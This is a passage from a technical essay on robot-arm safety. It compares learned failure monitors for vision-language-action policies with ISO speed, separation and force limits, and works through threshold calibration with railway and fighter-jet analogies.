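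### Rejecting a chunk before the robot moves

Pre-VLA (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) judges the actions themselves. It takes the instruction, the camera images, the robot's position and a proposed chunk of five actions, and outputs its confidence that the chunk is valid. If the confidence is too low, the VLA has to propose another, up to a total of five chunks.

Sun and colleagues labelled the training data for this monitor using a critic, a network that estimates how well an attempt is likely to go, instead of human labellers. They compared the critic's estimates before and after each chunk, and penalised chunks that came shortly before a failure such as a collision or a dropped object. A "valid" chunk therefore leaves the robot with a good chance of success, which is related to safety but not the same thing.

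Pre-VLA raised average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, from 30.79% for the VLA alone, a model called RynnVLA-002, to 37.62%. The test included 10,000 attempts in each of four groups. Picking at random from several proposed chunks gave no consistent improvement, so the gain came from how the monitor chose chunks and not merely from having more of them. On a separate set of test chunks, the monitor let through 2.0% of the invalid ones and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones.

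Two design choices make Pre-VLA unsuitable as the only protection. It doesn't check the first 20 steps of a task, to avoid blocking preparatory movements. And if all five chunks fail the check, the robot still carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. This keeps the task going, whereas a guard like Thumm and Althoff's would stop the arm.

Each check also takes 183.9 ms on average, and together with the extra proposals, the checks raised the average time per step from 0.61 to 1.10 s. A hand moving at only 0.5 m/s would cover 55 cm in that time, so the monitor could approve a chunk for a scene that has since changed.

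### Slowing down or holding when the evidence conflicts

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what the cameras show with what the robot is doing. It uses the joint readings and recent commands to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image and how the image should change. If the joints have moved but the image hasn't changed, the image is probably stale. ActFovea follows fixed rules and is not itself trained, but it addresses the same problem as learned monitors because it looks for signs that a learned policy's actions no longer match the scene, rather than for a dangerous distance.

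When the evidence conflicts, ActFovea can damp the robot's motion, shorten the execution horizon or hold the robot still. It can also repair some images, for example by removing a pattern that covers part of the view, and check the resulting actions before the robot carries them out.

Yu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated attempts for each disturbance, using LIBERO tasks and π0, the predecessor of π0.5:

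| Disturbance | Success without ActFovea | Success with ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern covers part of the image | 49.3% | 90.3% |
| Images arrive three frames late | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| The commands drift gradually | 83.1% | 90.1% |

In a fourth test, the cameras kept sending the same frozen image. ActFovea brought all 2,000 attempts to what Yu and colleagues call a safe failure. After it detected the problem, the robot carried out two more small actions on average, compared with 259 without the stopping mechanism.

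Simpler rules worked against some disturbances and not others. A short fixed horizon did almost as well as ActFovea against drifting commands (89.9%), but it cut success to 32.4% when the pattern was laid over the image, well below the policy on its own. A rule that held the robot still whenever the images were old reduced success to zero when every image was late. ActFovea's advantage comes largely from identifying the type of disturbance before choosing a response.

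The same researchers designed both the disturbances and the monitor, and real cameras may fail in ways they didn't simulate. ActFovea also needs clean images at the start of a task to repair later ones. A "safe failure" means only that the robot has almost stopped moving, and Yu and colleagues say that guarantees against collisions are out of scope.

### Learning a safety value from instructions

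Tabbara and colleagues want a monitor that users can instruct in ordinary language, such as "keep the cup upright" or "don't touch the bottle", so that engineers don't have to build a new one for each request. Their safety filter takes the camera images, the robot's position and the written constraint, and estimates a safety value for any action the policy proposes.

The value looks ahead. Let h(s) be negative if the constraint is already violated in state s, and positive otherwise. The value of the state is

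V(s) = min{h(s), max V(s′)}

where s′ is the state after the robot's next action, and the maximum is over all the actions it could take. The value is therefore the lowest level h will reach if the robot does its best to stay safe from now on. Suppose a full cup is tipping over. Nothing has spilled yet, so h is still positive, but if no action can save the cup, V is already negative. A monitor that only recognises spills would raise the alarm after the liquid was on the bench.

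For simple machines with known physics, engineers can calculate V and prove that a filter based on it works. For a robot that works from camera images, Tabbara and colleagues train a network to estimate V. The network's input is a latent representation, a list of numbers in which the encoder of π0.5 summarises the images, the text and the robot's position. This is why the filter is called a "latent safety filter".

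The filter accepts an action if its estimated value is above a small positive margin. Otherwise, it can switch to a second policy trained only to stay safe. Another version samples several actions from the safety policy, along with small variations of the rejected action. From those with a high enough value, it chooses the one closest to the rejected action, so the robot can often continue its task with a small correction. Sampling gave better results overall than switching directly to the safety policy.

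In simulated tests of picking and placing, wiping a table and stacking blocks, the filters reduced violations and partly transferred to constraints absent from their training, as long as these were of a familiar kind. The filters still depend on someone supplying h. A programmer can calculate it for a collision with a known obstacle, but for a spill the researchers propose having a vision-language model judge the images, so the filter would recognize spills only as reliably as that model does.

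### Slow answers and missing guarantees

A general objection to learned monitors is that they may respond too late. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that the delay from a safety check can make a correct decision useless when milliseconds matter. If a monitor takes 0.3 s to correctly predict that the example arm will hit a hand, the arm will have hit the hand by then. A more capable model might interpret the scene better but take even longer.

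Critics also object that a learned monitor has no worst-case guarantee. Pre-VLA's 2.0% miss rate is an average over test data similar to its training data. Suppose the example arm carries out 7,200 half-second chunks an hour, and one in a thousand is dangerous. A monitor with Pre-VLA's error rates would miss a dangerous chunk about once every seven hours and reject some 350 good ones every hour. In an unfamiliar workshop, these rates could be much higher. Conformal calibration can limit some error rates statistically, but it can't rule out a miss in the next minute. Tabbara and colleagues add a safety margin for errors in the learned value, but they can't prove that every error is smaller than the margin.

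Supporters can reply that a learned monitor can be paired with a simpler guard that checks distances every few milliseconds and can overrule the monitor. If the technician's hand comes too close, the guard stops the arm without waiting for the monitor. This leaves the monitor to handle slower problems. Suppose the arm is pushing a jar towards the edge of the bench at 10 cm/s and the edge is 10 cm away. The jar will take a second to get there, which is long enough for the monitor to run a 184 ms check and stop the arm. If the monitor makes a mistake, the jar might break, but the guard will still work.

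This works only if the monitor can add restrictions and never remove them. It may slow the arm, shorten its horizon or stop it, but it must not overrule the guard, even if it judges the scene harmless. The guard also needs sensors separate from the monitor's, for the same reason that it shouldn't share a camera with the policy.

The reply largely answers the objection for collisions, but not for the failures that made people want a learned monitor. A guard that measures distances won't detect that a cup of acid is tilting or that a heavy part is coming down on glass slides. If the monitor misses these, no lower-level safeguard will catch them. A lid would probably protect against an acid spill better than either the monitor or the guard.

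## The case for limiting speed and force

Many machine-safety engineers want a robot arm's movements to be safe whatever its software does, just as a lid on a cup of acid works whatever the software does. They think the AI should carry no safety function, so that its mistakes alone can't hurt anyone. They therefore limit the arm's speed, mass, force and closeness to people until any command the AI might give is tolerable. In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), Michael Bearman accepts that AI can make a warehouse more productive but argues that it should not be responsible for safety. Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, makes a similar point in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), saying that a machine can be clever on average and still be unsafe in the worst case.

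This view overlaps with the case for a verified guard, since something has to measure the distance and enforce the speed limit. But its supporters prefer fixed rules to elaborate predictions. Where they can, they rely on physical limits instead, because a light arm with weak motors can't hit anyone very hard, even if every sensor fails.

### How far away a person has to be

One method, speed and separation monitoring, keeps enough distance for the robot to stop before a person can reach it. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as

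S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance, the smallest distance at which the robot may keep moving as it is. S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

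Suppose a person walks towards the example arm at 1.6 m/s while the tip moves towards them at 1 m/s. Braking takes 0.2 s, and the three allowances add up to 0.2 m.

| | Guard (50 ms) | Supervisor (1 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, S_h | 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 m | 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 m |
| Robot's movement before braking, S_r | 0.05 m | 1.00 m |
| Braking distance, S_s | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Allowances, C + Z_d + Z_r | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
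| Separation needed, S_p | 0.75 m | 3.22 m |

With the guard, a person can work about an arm's length from the tip. If safety depended on a supervisor pressing stop, the factory would have to keep more than three metres clear around the robot arm.

The robot can also slow down as someone approaches, because a slower robot needs less distance. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the same terms to calculate the highest safe speed from the present distance S. If v_h is the person's speed, T_r the reaction time, a the deceleration and C all the allowances together, the limit is

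v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT_r − v_h

For the example arm with its guard, this gives 1 m/s at 75 cm, 0.52 m/s at 50 cm and 0.30 m/s at 40 cm. At 28 cm, the arm has to stand still. With only the supervisor, it would have to stand still whenever anyone was within 1.8 m.

A simpler arrangement uses a laser scanner and two fields around the robot. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes work cells in which the robot runs at full speed while the outer field is empty, slows in proportion to how far a person has crossed it, and stops when they enter the inner one. If the boundaries were at 1.5 m and 0.75 m, a person at 1.2 m would slow the arm to 60% of full speed. The researchers track where people stand over time, use this to propose new boundaries, and compare these with the old ones on cycle time and floor space.

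### Checking the constants

The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the 2024 edition uses 2 m/s for a reaching arm and 1.6 m/s for walking. If the distance calculated at 2 m/s is more than 0.5 m, engineers may use 1.6 m/s instead, as long as the result is at least 0.5 m. The example arm with its guard would need 0.85 m at 2 m/s, so the lower speed and the 0.75 m are acceptable.

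The separation distance now has a stronger legal basis than in 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) explains that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, did not address collaborative robotics, and that ISO/TS 15066 filled the gap. The second part of the new edition (ISO, 2025) incorporates most of the specification's requirements. Its annex on separation distance is normative, which means that anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it. However, the new edition still refers to the 2010 version of ISO 13855, not the 2024 version.

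The two versions share the same basic speeds, which ISO (2010) calls time-tested. But the 2010 version doesn't cover running, jumping or falling, so a technician who trips and falls towards the arm may reach it sooner than the formula allows for.

Researchers sometimes choose assumptions that reduce the required distance between people and robots. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that people approach at no more than 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With a reaction time of 0.08 s and a stopping time of 0.15 s, the usual 1.6 m/s would add 18 cm to the required distance.

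The robot's braking, reaction time and sensing can also change after installation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the required separation grows from about 1.90 m to 2.86 m. Weaker brakes account for 0.70 m of the increase, a reaction 60 ms slower for 0.156 m, and less certain sensing for 0.10 m. A person standing 2 m away, who was far enough from the robot before these changes, would now be 0.86 m too close. If the example arm lost half its braking power, its 0.75 m would increase to 1.17 m, even with no change to the software.

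The formula is hard to apply to humanoid robots. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a light curtain guards the open side of a humanoid's work area. The robot's stopping time depends on its balance controller and where it is in its stride, and it can walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side. The researchers therefore restrict its route and speed, and calculate the distance using the longest stopping time they measured. They present this distance as a worst-case estimate and do not claim that it is certified.

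### A robot that slows instead of stopping

In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues tested with real people whether slowing a robot down is useful. Their small six-jointed robot arm checked a braking motion before each step, much like Thumm and Althoff's guard. It stayed on its planned path and changed only its speed. In the comparison group, the arm stopped whenever a person came within 37 cm of its work area, regardless of where the arm was.

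Twenty-eight people with little or no experience of robots took part, 15 with the slowing robot and 13 with the stopping one. Each had to assemble a children's jigsaw puzzle on a table outside the robot's area, fetching the pieces one at a time from the robot's base. Everyone did this 12 times over three separate days, so that the results would not reflect only the robot's novelty.

| Median over all trials | Slowing robot | Stopping robot |
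|---|---|---|
| Robot's idle time | 36.2 s | 56.6 s |
| Person's time to finish the puzzle | 137.4 s | 128.5 s |

The slowing robot lost 36% less time, and it still had this advantage on the last day. The people's own times did not differ statistically significantly. One participant with the slowing robot said they took pieces from the left when the arm moved to the right, which helps only if the robot reacts to where the person is.

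Perceived safety rose in both groups. The groups did not differ after one trial, but after 12 trials the people with the stopping robot felt safer. Pereira and colleagues suggest this was because the robot stopped earlier and further away. Six of the 15 people with the slowing robot agreed they needed more time to adapt to it, compared with one of the 13 with the stopping robot. A factory that chooses the slowing robot might therefore gain robot time but lose some of its workers' confidence, at least at first.

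The conditions favoured the slowing robot. A motion-capture system located people with a total delay of only 12 ms, the arm never exceeded 0.43 m/s, and it could not trap anyone. Slower sensors would reduce the slowing robot's advantage.

### How hard the robot may touch someone

Even 75 cm is too much when a person and a robot assemble the same part. The second method, power and force limiting, lets the robot touch people but limits how hard. Like the SARA shield guard, it distinguishes between clamping a body part and briefly bumping one that can move away. ISO/TS 15066 sets force and pressure limits for each region of the body, and for most regions it allows twice as much in a brief impact as in clamping. It allows no increase for the face or skull, and designers must prevent contact with the head wherever reasonably practicable.

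The pressure limits are based on pain, not injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The limits are the 75th percentile of these values, so some volunteers felt pain at lower pressures. The force limits come from a review of earlier studies.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a spring. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F_max has absorbed an energy of F_max²/2k. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives

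v_max = F_max √((1/m_r + 1/m_h)/k)

The effective mass of the body part is m_h. The robot's effective mass, m_r, is the load it carries plus half the mass of its moving parts. Suppose the example arm has 10 kg of moving parts, so m_r is 5 kg with an empty gripper and 15 kg when it holds a 10 kg casting. For the chest, the specification gives a force limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg, so the speed limit with the empty gripper is 0.84 m/s. The speeds in the table are for a brief impact.

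| Body region | Force limit, clamped | Force limit, brief impact | Top speed, empty gripper | Top speed, 10 kg casting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 1.40 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| Forearm | 160 N | 320 N | 1.34 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 0.84 m/s | 0.54 m/s |

At 1 m/s, the arm is allowed to bump a free hand but not a chest. The casting hardly changes the speed limit for the hand, which is light and gets knocked aside, but it cuts the limit for the chest by more than a third. If the hand is against the bench and can't move away, the speed limit is only about 0.23 m/s, based on the lower force limit and the same spring model, and the motors must also stop pushing. These speeds assume a blunt surface, because a sharp edge can exceed the pressure limit at a force that would be harmless from a blunt one.

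In the 2025 standard, the annex with the contact limits is informative, meaning it is guidance, while the annex on separation is normative. The first part of the standard also introduces a class for very weak robots. According to IBF Solutions, the control systems of these robots have to meet lower requirements because the robots do not pose a significant hazard.

### People who flinch

A person may react before the robot touches them. *Expectable Motion Unit* (Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of how often a robot arm startles people who are busy with something else. Twenty-nine participants answered a quiz on a tablet while the arm moved nearby. From time to time the arm approached, at 25 cm/s in one set of trials and at 55 cm/s to 1 m/s in another, and stopped between 0 and 25 cm from the tablet. Two people then checked videos of the trials for signs of startle or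 surprise.

The first approach startled people far more than later ones, so the researchers left it out of their model. From the later approaches, they calculated a speed limit for each distance that should keep such reactions to 15% of approaches or fewer. This limit fell from about 40 cm/s at 25 cm to 3 cm/s at the edge of the tablet. The arm also had a separate limit based on injury data, and it always moved at the lowest of the two limits and the speed its task allowed.

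Eleven people tested the combined limits. When the arm stopped 10 cm away or further, they reacted in at most 13% of approaches. When it stopped at the edge of the tablet, about 4 cm from their fingertips, one reviewer counted reactions in 25% of approaches and the other in 50%, although the arm was moving at only 3 cm/s and could hardly have hurt anyone. Kirschner and colleagues report success at five of the six distances, but that depends on which reviewer's count one uses, because at 5 cm the first counted reactions in 19% of approaches and the second in 14%.

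These figures probably overstate the danger, because the researchers counted rapid blinking and raised eyebrows as reactions, along with jerking shoulders. They also warn that the results don't generalise to other robots and tasks. Still, contact limits cover only what the robot does to the person. A technician who jerks away from a slow, soft arm can hit her elbow on a shelf or drop whatever she is holding.

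### What the limits cost and what they miss

The most common complaint about strict limits is that they make robots too slow to be worth buying. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that factories typically set one constant speed based on the worst possible collision at a workstation. If someone's chest could be in the way, the example arm would have to carry every casting at 0.54 m/s, even when the room was empty. Safeguards that allow for every human movement also slow robots down. Beckert, Pereira and Althoff address this problem in *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory* by combining two limits. The arm must be able to stop before anyone moving at up to 1.6 m/s can reach it, and if someone moves faster than that, the arm must be below a set speed when they touch.

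Other remedies bring AI back into the safety function. The deep-learning framework locates people's body parts in camera images and lets the robot speed up when they are far enough away. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose thermal cameras to tell people from delivery vehicles, so that the robot needn't slow down for a vehicle. In both cases, a recognition error can make the robot move faster near a person. Clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal, so a well-covered worker is harder to recognise. Anyone who thinks AI should not be part of the safety function has to give up these speed gains or verify the recognition separately.

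The limits also don't address harm from causes other than the arm's own impact. A 5 kg part that falls one metre lands with about 49 joules of energy, roughly twenty times that of the unloaded example arm at 1 m/s. A strict limit on gripping force could make a drop more likely. Acid can burn someone even if the arm spills it slowly, and ISO's 2025 standard explicitly excludes hazards from loads such as acids and molten metals.

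Supporters can reply that no single measure covers everything, and that speed and force limits still cap how hard the arm can hit the technician if the policy misreads the scene or the monitor misses the error. This seems right to me for a robot that always carries the same part with the same tool, but a policy that can pick up anything on the bench can change the robot's effective mass and the sharpness of what it is holding.

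ISO classifies the whole application as collaborative or not, including the tool and the workpiece, rather than the robot alone. Engineers would therefore have to set the limits for the heaviest and sharpest object within the arm's reach. Removing a knife from the bench might allow more speed than any improvement to the robot's policy.

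## Where to set the divergence threshold

Limits on speed and force reduce the harm a collision does, but engineers still have to decide how far a machine may stray from its approved plan before triggering a stop. The geometry of the workspace sets an upper bound on this threshold, because the machine must come to rest before it hits something. Vibration and measurement noise set a lower bound, because they would keep triggering false alarms if the threshold were any narrower. On some machines the lower bound is higher than the upper one, so no threshold works.

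### The widest threshold that still prevents a collision

Suppose the example arm is carrying its part along the planned line, and a steel fixture stands 15 cm to one side. A fault makes the tip drift towards the fixture. After the drift crosses the threshold, the tip keeps moving sideways until braking begins, and then through its braking distance. The monitor may also underestimate the drift by as much as its measurement error. The widest admissible threshold is whatever remains of the clearance:

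D_max = c − vt − v²/2a − e

Here, c is the clearance, v the sideways speed, t the latency, a the deceleration and e the sensing error. With a drift of 0.5 m/s, the guard's latency of 50 ms and an error of 2 cm, this gives

0.15 − 0.025 − 0.025 − 0.02 = 0.08 m

The tolerance of 5 cm in the arm's approval is therefore narrow enough, with 3 cm to spare. If the arm depends on the supervisor, who needs 1 s, the result is

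0.15 − 0.5 − 0.025 − 0.02 = −0.395 m

A negative result means no threshold works. Even if an alarm sounded at the first millimetre of drift, the tip would hit the fixture before the supervisor started the brakes. A threshold can work at this drift speed only if the latency is below 0.21 s, but the fastest average in the 1987 pilot experiment was 0.25 s.

The result depends heavily on the assumed sideways speed. If the tip could turn and move sideways at its full 1 m/s, D_max would be −2 cm even with the guard. An engineer who can't rule this out needs more clearance, or a guard that limits the sideways speed as well as the position.

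The formula also assumes that the obstacle doesn't move. A hand moving at 2 m/s would cover 30 cm, twice the clearance, in the 0.15 s the drifting arm needs to stop. A threshold on the arm's path can protect fixtures, but people need a guard that measures their distance from the arm.

### How many false alarms a threshold causes

A threshold of 1 mm would also satisfy the formula, but the arm would hardly ever move. A monitor running at 1 kHz makes 3.6 million checks an hour. If noise pushes one reading in a million over the threshold, the arm stops needlessly 3.6 times an hour, or about 29 times in an eight-hour shift.

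Even that rate requires a fairly wide threshold. Suppose the arm's normal deviations from its line follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. One reading in a million lies more than 4.9 cm from the line, so the engineer can choose a threshold between 4.9 and 8 cm. With a less precise arm, whose standard deviation is 2 cm, the lower bound rises to 9.8 cm, which is above the 8 cm upper bound, so no threshold meets both limits. The arm would have to move more slowly, track its path better or work further from the fixture.

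A common way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alarm only after several readings in a row exceed the threshold. If the errors are independent and each reading exceeds the threshold by accident with probability p, k readings in a row do so with probability pᵏ. Each extra reading delays the alarm by one cycle, during which the tip keeps drifting. The table is for a threshold so tight that 1% of readings exceed it by accident, and a drift of 0.5 m/s.

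| Readings required in a row | False alarms per hour at 1 kHz | Extra drift at 1 kHz | False alarms per hour at 20 Hz | Extra drift at 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0 | 720 | 0 |
| 2 | 360 | 0.05 cm | 7.2 | 2.5 cm |
| 3 | 3.6 | 0.1 cm | 0.07 | 5 cm |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.15 cm | 0.0007 | 7.5 cm |

Waiting for more readings uses almost none of the 8 cm if the monitor runs in the fast loop, but if it runs at the learned policy's 20 Hz, waiting for a fourth reading uses 7.5 cm.

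However, the assumption of independence makes the fast loop look better than it is, because readings taken 1 ms apart usually share their errors. A vibrating joint stays off its planned path for many milliseconds, and a reflection that disrupts a sensor for half a second produces 500 bad readings in a row. The real false-alarm rate will fall much more slowly than the table suggests, so engineers have to measure it on the machine.

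### Setting a threshold from successful runs

A learned monitor usually outputs a score without units, so the formula for D_max can't be applied to it. A failure score of 0.7, for example, can't be converted to centimetres. Researchers therefore tend to use conformal calibration, which derives the threshold from successful runs.

Suppose the example arm has completed 19 successful runs, and an engineer notes the highest score that the monitor gave during each. In ascending order, the last three are 0.62, 0.71 and 0.90. She is willing to accept a false alarm in at most 10% of successful runs, so she sets the threshold at the 18th value, 0.71. Before the next successful run, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.71 only if it comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. In general, with n runs and an accepted false-alarm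 rate of α, the threshold is the value with rank

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The argument doesn't assume a normal distribution or require any knowledge of how the monitor works, which explains much of its appeal. But the 10% applies to whole runs, so if each run takes ten seconds, the arm completes 360 an hour and may raise 36 false alarms. To get down to one per eight-hour shift, the engineer would need at least 2,879 successful runs for calibration. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, so even a monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it.

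Scores often rise and fall in the course of a task, for example when the gripper touches an object, and a constant threshold ignores this. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, let the threshold vary with time. Their monitor, FAIL-Detect, splits the successful runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score μ at each moment t. In the second, the software finds each run's largest deviation from that average, scaled by a factor s that allows for larger deviations at some moments than at others. It then takes the value h that 95% of these largest deviations stay below, and sets the threshold at

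η(t) = μ(t) + h × s(t)

This relies on exchangeability, which means that the new run could have been any one of the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which uses the same method, notes that the false-alarm guarantee holds only under this condition, and that researchers can't calibrate on tasks they haven't seen. If the arm now has to carry a heavier part, it sags a little and moves less smoothly, so even its successful runs score higher. The next run is then more likely to come 19th or 20th than 5th, and the 10% false-alarm rate no longer holds. Conditions could also change so that failures score lower, in which case the monitor would miss more of them without any increase in false alarms to reveal the problem.

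### Detection in practice: FAIL-Detect and SAFE

FAIL-Detect learns only from successful runs, since failures are too varied to collect. Its best version measures how much the robot's current observations differ from the training data. Xu and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks and on a pair of real arms that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would score 50%. With the best version in each case, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real arms.

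The lead times were modest. On average, the best versions raised the alarm before a successful run would have ended, which is weak evidence that anyone could still have prevented the failure. In Xu and colleagues' examples, the alarm came as the gripper lost its hold on an object or as the second fold of the towel failed. That is early enough to stop the robot from continuing, but too late to save a dropped object. Calculating the score took 33 to 40 ms per step on a workstation graphics card, which would use most of the 50 ms available to the example arm's guard.

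FAIL-Detect also shows that calibrated thresholds can stop working when conditions change. In simulation, thresholds set under normal conditions still worked after the researchers moved a camera by 10 cm. On the real arms, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the white and grey towels from the training data with a green one. With the old thresholds, most versions of the detector performed worse, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successful runs were slow and jerky, so the alarms may have been partly justified. Recalibrating under the new conditions helped, but a factory would have to collect new successful runs each time it changed the towel.

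*SAFE* (2025) trains one failure detector for many tasks. The detector uses the internal features of a vision-language-action model (VLA) and learns from both successful and failed runs. The main measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one. Guessing would give 50%. On simulated tasks it had not been trained on, the better of two versions averaged 78%. On a real arm, it reached 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones.

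To judge the timing, people watched videos of the failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. SAFE often raised its alarm earlier. With one policy, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly moved. It may have detected starting positions or tasks that the policy tends to fail at, which is useful before a task begins but doesn't help locate a fault during it. In the examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

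On new tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate stayed close to its calibrated target on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three.

### Stronger results since

Researchers have since worked on both weaknesses, timing and calibration. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) traces SAFE's poor timing to its labels, which mark every moment of a failed run as a failure, even the first seconds, when the robot had done nothing wrong. As a result, SAFE's alarms come too early or too late. FailureSpot learns from labels for individual moments. To reduce the labeling work, it first trains on automatically detected signs of trouble, such as frozen motion or successive action chunks that contradict each other. People then label only the runs on which its predictions are least certain. Detection improved for both whole runs and individual moments.

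In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) prepare for changed conditions by creating some in advance. They add distracting objects or clutter, reword the instruction, run the policy again, and use these runs for training and calibration. On a real arm controlled by the VLA π0, this raised SAFE's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54. F1 falls when a detector misses failures or raises false alarms. However, so many runs failed that a detector predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. With another policy, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly better than the 0.77 for always predicting failure.

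The most promising result is from November 2026. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, train a detector called VLA-TuG on the part of each failed run before the failure, so that it learns what trouble looks like beforehand. On new tasks, this improved a measure of early detection by up to 30% over the best earlier learned detector. VLA-TuG also calibrates for missed failures as well as false alarms. The user chooses a highest false-alarm rate α and a lowest rate β of failures detected in time, and the method looks for thresholds that satisfy both with probability 1 − δ:

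P(false-alarm rate ≤ α and early-detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ

If no threshold can meet both targets, the calibration can show this before anyone relies on the monitor, much as a negative D_max does for a distance. Under familiar conditions, both targets held every time the method certified a threshold, compared with 57 to 71% for earlier detectors. On new tasks, the false-alarm target held in 40 to 86% of cases, compared with 0 to 21% for the earlier detectors. This is a big improvement, but the target still failed in at least 14% of cases, which makes it hard to base a safety case on the guarantee.

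Podolinsky and colleagues also use a lenient standard for timing, counting an alarm as early if it comes no later than when an annotator saw the failure begin. The example arm needs 0.25 s to stop from full speed, so an alarm a few milliseconds before it knocks over a jar would count as early but come too late to save the jar. Detectors of this kind also produce a new score only when the policy computes a new chunk. With half-second chunks, the arm can travel 50 cm between two scores.

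### Trains: room for the driver's reaction

Railways have had to set such thresholds for much longer, and for machines that take kilometres to stop. The European Train Control System (ETCS) has a computer on board that repeatedly works out whether the train can still stop before a given point, such as the end of the track it may use. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains how the limits fit together. The computer starts at the stopping point and works backwards along the curve that the train would follow under emergency braking. It then places several limits in front of that curve, and the train reaches them in this order:

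| Limit | What happens there |
|---|---|
| Indication | The display invites the driver to brake |
| Permitted speed | The driver is now too fast and gets a more visible warning |
| Warning | An additional alarm sounds |
| Service brake intervention (optional) | The computer applies the ordinary brakes |
| Emergency brake intervention | The computer applies the emergency brakes |

The distances allow time for the driver to react. For a passenger train, the system leaves 9 s between the indication and the permitted speed, and another 4 s before emergency braking if the computer doesn't use the ordinary brakes. At 300 km/h, the train travels 1,083 m in these 13 s, which is only about 14% of the 7,513 m from the indication to the stopping point in the agency's example.

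Most of the rest is braking distance, which the computer calculates pessimistically. It assumes that the train may be going faster than its instruments show, and that it may keep accelerating while the brakes build up force, which takes 2.5 s in this example. It also uses less than three quarters of the brakes' nominal deceleration. One correction factor allows for variation between brakes, so that on dry rails the train will achieve the assumed deceleration in all but one of a billion emergency stops, and another allows for wet rails. The European Railway Agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) lists the same limits for the current version of the system.

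This caution also causes false alarms. *ETCS Braking curves*, an analysis by the signalling equipment maker AŽD, considers a train that is already braking gently and will stop about 30 m before its target. The computer may still intervene, because two of its assumptions make the curves stricter than necessary. The agency describes the optional service brake limit as a way to avoid too many emergency stops, which can damage the train and track.

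The example arm could use the same principle. ETCS has no single threshold in metres, because the limits move with the train's measured speed. If the arm's monitor measures how fast the tip is drifting, it can recalculate D_max in every cycle:

| Sideways speed | Widest threshold with the guard | Widest threshold with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m/s | 12.7 cm | 8.0 cm |
| 0.1 m/s | 12.4 cm | 2.9 cm |
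| 0.5 m/s | 8.0 cm | none |
| 1 m/s | none | none |

If the robot drifts at 5 cm/s, a railway-style arrangement is possible, in which the supervisor gets a warning first and the guard brakes only if she doesn't respond. At 10 cm/s, the warning would have to come at 2.9 cm of divergence to give her time to respond, well below the 4.9 cm threshold that limits noise to one false alarm per million readings. At that speed or faster, the guard therefore has to decide without her.

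### Fighter jets: waiting until the last moment

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) activates as late as it can to avoid interrupting deliberate low flying. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, lists among the requirements that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground, and must then fly the aircraft automatically.

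The computer repeatedly calculates the escape path the jet would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The system carries out the escape only when the path is about to come closer to the ground than a set margin.

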